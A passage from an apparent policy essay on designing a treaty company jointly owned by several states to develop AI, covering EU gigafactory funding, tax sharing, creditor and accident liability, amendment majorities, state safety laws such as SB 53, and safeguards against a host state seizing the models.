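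The Centre wants countries such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada to join as equal partners. But the Council of the European Union, where only EU governments vote, can rewrite a joint undertaking's founding regulation. Switzerland would not have the veto it holds over important changes at the Bank for International Settlements.

An article in Science|Business, *The European Commission is playing with words*, reports a related objection from a network of European AI laboratories. The network attributes CERN's success partly to its founding treaty, which gave it legitimacy and stable finances, and to its independence from industry and from bodies such as the European Commission. A joint undertaking is probably the better choice if EU members supply nearly all the money, but Britain and Canada would have good reason to insist on a treaty if they supplied a third of it.

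The EU has since used EuroHPC for a narrower purpose. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) allows it to support AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres for training and running AI models. A consortium, which can include private firms, builds and runs each one. The EU pays up to 17 per cent of the cost of the computing infrastructure, and participating states pay at least as much. If the infrastructure costs 4 billion euros and the EU pays its maximum of 680 million, the states must pay at least another 680 million, which leaves the consortium to pay up to 2.64 billion and all the running costs. The EU can also support a gigafactory by promising to buy computing time of the same value.

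The governments keep control much as they do at Urenco. A committee of the Commission and the states that provide funding must approve any change of control, any move of critical assets out of the EU and any sensitive deal with outside users. EU law governs the agreement with the consortium, followed by the host state's law, and disputes go to the Court of Justice. If EuroHPC still owns part of the equipment when a gigafactory closes, the consortium pays to dismantle it, whereas Eurochemic's founders never settled who would pay such costs.

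*Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the EU was seeking bids worth 30 billion euros, with only about 1 billion committed. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (Open Future, 2026) quotes the call for bids, which describes the model as "predominantly industrial, market-driven". The gigafactories will provide computing power to AI developers, but they do not make the EU's governments joint owners of an AI developer.

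### A charter for three owners

Suppose three states found a treaty company to develop AI. State A owns 50 per cent of the shares and hosts the company, B owns 30 per cent and C owns 20. The first article of their charter could read:

> This treaty governs the company, and the statutes apply where the treaty has no rule. A's company and contract law applies to everything else. No change in that law reduces the rights of B or C in the company.

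Choosing an ordinary company under A's law gives suppliers, lenders and staff a complete set of familiar rules. The danger is that only A's parliament can change those rules. Germany promised to protect the Moselle company's owners if it changed its company law, but the owners would have had to wait for Germany to act. The last sentence of this article protects B and C automatically. The rest of A's law would still apply as amended, so a supplier would not have to search for rules that A had repealed decades earlier.

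The charter should deal separately with the rules that State A applies to everyone on its territory, such as those on building, electricity and AI safety. These rules should bind the company unless the treaty names an exemption. Leaving exemptions to a later agreement could cause long uncertainty, as it did at Basel-Mulhouse Airport.

A developer will probably have data centres in several countries, and local rules on safety and land use will apply at each. Forethought, for example, would put half of its project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. Registering the company in A therefore does not put all its work under A's law.

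### Lawsuits and the protection of models

An AI developer hires staff, buys chips and sells services, so it has little need for immunity from ordinary claims. The second article could therefore be short:

> The company has no immunity from suit. A creditor with a final judgment may seize its money and other property, but not its models, their weights or the computers that hold them.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy of the model. In an ordinary bankruptcy, a liquidator would try to sell the weights because they might be the company's most valuable asset. The highest bidder could be someone the owners would never have allowed to use the model. Eurochemic's convention protected the company's plant and nuclear materials from creditors for a similar reason.

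The owners could instead grant immunity with an exception for commercial activity, as American law does. But that exception did not help the Indian villagers who sued the International Finance Corporation, and a person harmed abroad by an AI model could face the same problem. Waiving immunity in the treaty is simpler, although courts would still have to decide which country should hear a claim.

B and C may worry that A's courts will favour A. The owners could agree to send disputes among themselves, or between an owner and the company, to arbitration outside A. Everyone else should keep access to ordinary courts, since few employees or accident victims can afford international arbitration.

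### Sharing the profit

Suppose the company makes a profit of 10 billion dollars, pays 25 per cent corporation tax to A, and distributes the rest to its owners. A collects 2.5 billion dollars, and the owners divide 7.5 billion.

| Billion dollars | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Dividends after tax | 3.75 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Total with the tax | 6.25 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Total with an exemption | 5 | 3 | 2 |

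With the tax, A owns half the company but receives 62.5 per cent of the profit. Compared with an exemption, A gains the tax multiplied by the share of the company it does not own, or 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 billion. B loses 750 million and C loses 500 million. The distortion would be larger if C, the smallest owner, were the host, because it would gain 2.5 × 0.8 = 2 billion by taxing the company.

The owners can correct this without an exemption by sharing the tax, much as France and Switzerland do at their airport. If A collects the tax and shares it 50:30:20, the three states end up with the same 5, 3 and 2 billion.

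The choice matters more if the company reinvests its profit, as an AI developer is likely to do while it is buying chips and building data centres. If it paid no dividends, a tax that A did not share would give A 2.5 billion in cash and the other owners nothing. An exemption would be better for growth because it would leave the company all 10 billion to invest. A shared tax would leave it 7.5 billion but give the governments some income before the company pays dividends.

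A also needs compensation for what the company costs it, such as policing and new roads, so the charter could let A charge for specific services at cost. The charter should also prohibit A from taxing the dividends paid to B and C, since that would bring back part of the problem.

In its early years the company may have no profit to tax, so taxes on purchases could matter more. The Centre for Future Generations expects about 25 billion euros of spending on data centres. If a 20 per cent value added tax applied to all of it and the institution could not recover the tax, the bill would rise by 5 billion euros. Businesses can usually recover this tax, but a research body that gives its results away may not be able to. The charter should therefore cover sales taxes and customs duties as well as the tax on profits.

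### Paying for debts and accidents

A charter with no rule on debts would leave creditors in the position of the Tin Council's brokers. The three owners could write:

> Holding shares does not make an owner liable for the company's debts. Each owner must pay any amount still unpaid on the shares it has subscribed for when an independent trustee calls for it.

If the owners subscribe 40 billion dollars and pay in 10 billion, the trustee can call for the remaining 30 billion, with 15 billion coming from A, 9 billion from B and 6 billion from C. The trustee is important because the owner governments control the board, which might delay a call that they would have to pay. Lenders would more readily accept weaker rights over the company's models if they could rely on this money.

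Accident victims cannot protect themselves in advance as lenders can. If an attacker stole one of the company's models and used it to shut down a hospital, limited liability would leave the hospital with any losses the company lacked the money to cover.

EuroHPC must compensate people for damage that its staff cause in their work, but only from its own resources. An AI developer should have more money available for such claims. The owners could reserve 10 of the 30 billion in unpaid capital for people injured by the company's products or failures, and let the trustee demand that money before the company is insolvent. A disaster could still exceed the reserve, and the owners would then have to decide whether to pay more.

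The charter also has to settle what happens to the models if the company closes. Someone would need to keep the weights secure or destroy them, much as someone had to guard Eurochemic's waste. Weights are cheap to store but expensive to guard against a determined government. The owners should decide in advance who does this and set aside the money, because after a failure each might want a copy for itself and prefer that the others pay for the security.

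### Changing the charter

The size of the required majority can have unexpected effects. With shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, a two-thirds majority works exactly like a simple one. A needs one partner, either partner will do, and B and C cannot outvote A. If the threshold is three quarters, A needs B, and C's votes never matter. Above 80 per cent, all three have to agree. The charter could combine two of these rules:

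Owners with two thirds of the votes may amend the statutes, but all three governments must expressly agree to any change to the company's purpose, seat, votes, inspection rules or limits on liability.

The first sentence gives C as much influence as B over ordinary amendments. The second prevents A and one partner from removing a protection that the other partner relied on when it joined. It also requires express consent, whereas Eurofima's governments agree by not objecting. A government should not lose its right to inspect an AI developer because it missed a deadline.

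Technical limits need a faster procedure. In 2023 Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations for training runs outside the joint project. In 2026 Forethought proposed 10²⁷, a thousand times as much. The two plans differ in other ways, but a treaty with the lower figure would probably have been outdated within three years. Eurofima's latest amendments took 140 days even though no government objected. The board could set these limits in an annex, and any of the three governments could suspend a relaxation for, say, 60 days while they negotiated.

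Forethought's draft sets out an interim arrangement, to be replaced within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat's smaller members benefited from a similar promise because everyone expected America's lead in satellites to shrink. With AGI, the state with the most computing power could instead be far stronger by the time talks on the replacement began. Forethought recognises that growing American dominance would make the United States less willing to accept such a bargain. B and C should therefore secure their permanent rights before the company succeeds.

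### When immunity blocks oversight

Several American states now regulate the developers of the most capable AI models. California's SB 53 requires them to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a similar law, the RAISE Act, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if their developers make them available in New York. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

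Suppose A is the United States and the company has its offices in California. If the treaty gave it the privileges of the Bank for International Settlements, which a private developer does not have, these laws would be much harder to enforce against it. The company might have a duty to report a dangerous incident, but a court could not hear a case against it for failing to do so. Officials could not enter its premises without its consent. It could refuse an auditor's request for test results on the ground that its archives are inviolable, meaning that no authority may search or seize them.

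The federal government could use a treaty to exempt the company from SB 53 without California's consent, because a treaty that has effect in American law overrides state law. The company could still publish its safety framework voluntarily, but audits and incident reports are most useful when a developer would prefer to withhold information.

Whistleblowers would be especially exposed. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects them through the state's Labor Code. A treaty company with its own staff regulations, like the institute at Saint-Louis, might not be subject to that code. If it also adopted the secrecy agreements that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed, an engineer who reported a danger to the authorities could face prison.

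Even without immunity, the company might argue that these laws do not cover it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the word "person" in its definitions, and American courts often presume that "person" excludes governments. The argument is weak for a company that is legally separate from its owners, and the treaty could rule it out in one sentence.

If the owners insist on immunity, the treaty should waive it in advance for cases brought by regulators. Otherwise the board would have to decide whether to waive it just when it had the strongest reason to refuse. The waiver also has to cover searches and documents, because permission to sue the company does not by itself let anyone inspect its computers.

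Inspection rights are more useful than waivers because inspectors can find a problem before anyone is harmed. EuroHPC must open its sites to auditors and give them all the information they need, including electronic files. EU fraud investigators can also carry out on-the-spot checks. These rules protect public money, but the owners of an AI developer could give safety inspectors the same access. Inspectors could examine a model on the premises without taking a copy, and could be required to hold security clearance, as visitors to Urenco's restricted areas are.

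The treaty could also name the laws that the company must obey. This would remove doubts about whether SB 53 applied, but a list of statutes can go out of date quickly. New York's legislature replaced the text of the RAISE Act in 2026, before it had taken effect, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that enforcement will begin only in January 2027. A treaty that named the 2025 text would have referred to a law that no longer existed. A more durable article would describe the laws instead:

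> The company obeys the AI safety laws of every place where it develops or offers its models, as they apply to private developers at the time. Regulators and a joint inspectorate of the three owners may enter its premises and examine its models and records. It may not claim immunity against either.

The words about private developers limit A's power. A can tighten audit rules for the whole industry, but it cannot write a special safety law to take control of the company. The article does not resolve every conflict. For example, A might require the company to publish something that B requires it to keep secret. The owners would need a quick arbitration procedure for such cases, and the company could give the information to both regulators in confidence until the arbitrators decided.

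### The risk that the host takes over

B and C may want immunity, even if they have no wish to avoid safety rules, because the company's offices, engineers and main computers are in A. If the company develops a model of great military or economic value, A could decide to keep it.

A prohibition on expropriation would give states B and C a legal claim if state A seized the model, but perhaps not much more. An arbitrator could order A to return the model or pay compensation. By then A might have used the model for months, and no payment could restore the balance between the three states. A promise by A not to enter the building is no stronger, because it also depends on A's willingness to keep it.

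Forethought therefore adds technical safeguards. The leaders of all the founding members would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. If technically feasible, each founding member would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and decrypting them would require two thirds of the founders to agree.

These measures help, but someone who seizes a running data centre may still be able to copy the model's weights, because a model in use needs them in working form. The switches also create a risk if one state can use them alone. C, which owns a fifth of the invented company, could then stop all its work whenever it wanted a concession. The three owners could instead require any two of them to act together to shut the system down or to restore the weights elsewhere. A could then do neither alone, and if A seized the company, B and C could still shut the system down.

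A could also gain control without seizing anything, by refusing visas to engineers from B, delaying a power connection or using export rules to stop the company from sending model weights to C. The charter should oblige A to issue the permits and export licences that the company needs, as the Treaty of Washington gave Urenco access to data from its American plant. If A refuses, arbitrators should rule on the dispute within days.

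The company can still be subject to safety regulation. The treaty can prohibit A from requisitioning the company or giving orders to its staff, but still allow inspections. B and C could each have the right to send an observer, to make it harder for A to disguise a takeover as an inspection. In an emergency, A should be able to stop a dangerous system at once, without taking possession of it. If B or C objected, arbitrators could decide after 14 days whether the stop should continue.

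### Switzerland as a neutral seat

The owners could avoid some of these problems by placing the company's seat in a fourth country. Switzerland is an obvious candidate because it already hosts the Bank for International Settlements and Eurofima. It also has an existing legal status for organisations that resemble intergovernmental ones.

Switzerland can grant privileges to a "quasi-governmental international organisation" under its Host State Act. Most of the organisation's members must be states, public-law organisations or bodies with governmental functions. It must also have a structure similar to an intergovernmental organisation's and operate in at least two states. A company owned by three governments could meet these conditions if it had suitable governing bodies and data centres in more than one country.

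The general conditions are harder to meet. The organisation must pursue international, non-profit purposes and work in the field of international relations, and its presence must be of special interest to Switzerland. A company that distributes 10 billion dollars to its owners is unlikely to count as non-profit. The three states could instead found a non-profit body that reinvested all its income or spent it on public purposes, but they would have to give up the dividends. They might also set up a non-profit parent in Switzerland that owned an ordinary, profit-making company. The Swiss authorities would probably examine this arrangement closely, and they could refuse privileges, because the act provides only that an organisation "may" receive them.

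The Swiss Confederation's *Host State Ordinance* (2007) lists what a successful applicant can receive:

- inviolable archives
- exemption from direct taxes
- exemption from indirect taxes
- freedom to hold, transfer and convert funds

The list does not include immunity from suit or inviolable premises. A supplier could therefore sue the organisation, and inspectors with a legal power of entry could enter its premises. The Swiss ordinance also allows tax exemptions on the salaries of non-Swiss staff and frees them from entry and residence requirements. Board members can receive immunity for their official acts and protection for their documents.

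For an AI developer, the inviolable archives are the main drawback. Safety tests, incident reports and perhaps the models themselves could count as part of the archives, so an inspector allowed into the building might have no right to examine them. However, Switzerland can grant "some or all" of the privileges, so the owners could ask for the tax exemptions and the free movement of funds without the protection of archives and of board members' documents.

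A neutral seat also changes the tax problem. If Switzerland taxed the company's 10 billion dollars of profit at 25 per cent, the three owners would receive 3.75, 2.25 and 1.5 billion. No owner would gain at another's expense, but together they would lose 2.5 billion to a state that had invested nothing. All three would therefore have the same reason to ask for an exemption, and Switzerland would have to decide whether the company's presence was worth the lost revenue.

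The seat would not protect computers in other countries. If the company were registered in Geneva but trained its models in A, A could still enter the data centre, cut its power or take its chips. The owners would need to move much of the computing power out of A, or obtain from A the same promises a host country would make. They could also negotiate a special treaty with Switzerland, as the founders of the Bank for International Settlements did, if they wanted dividends or protections that the ordinary status does not allow.
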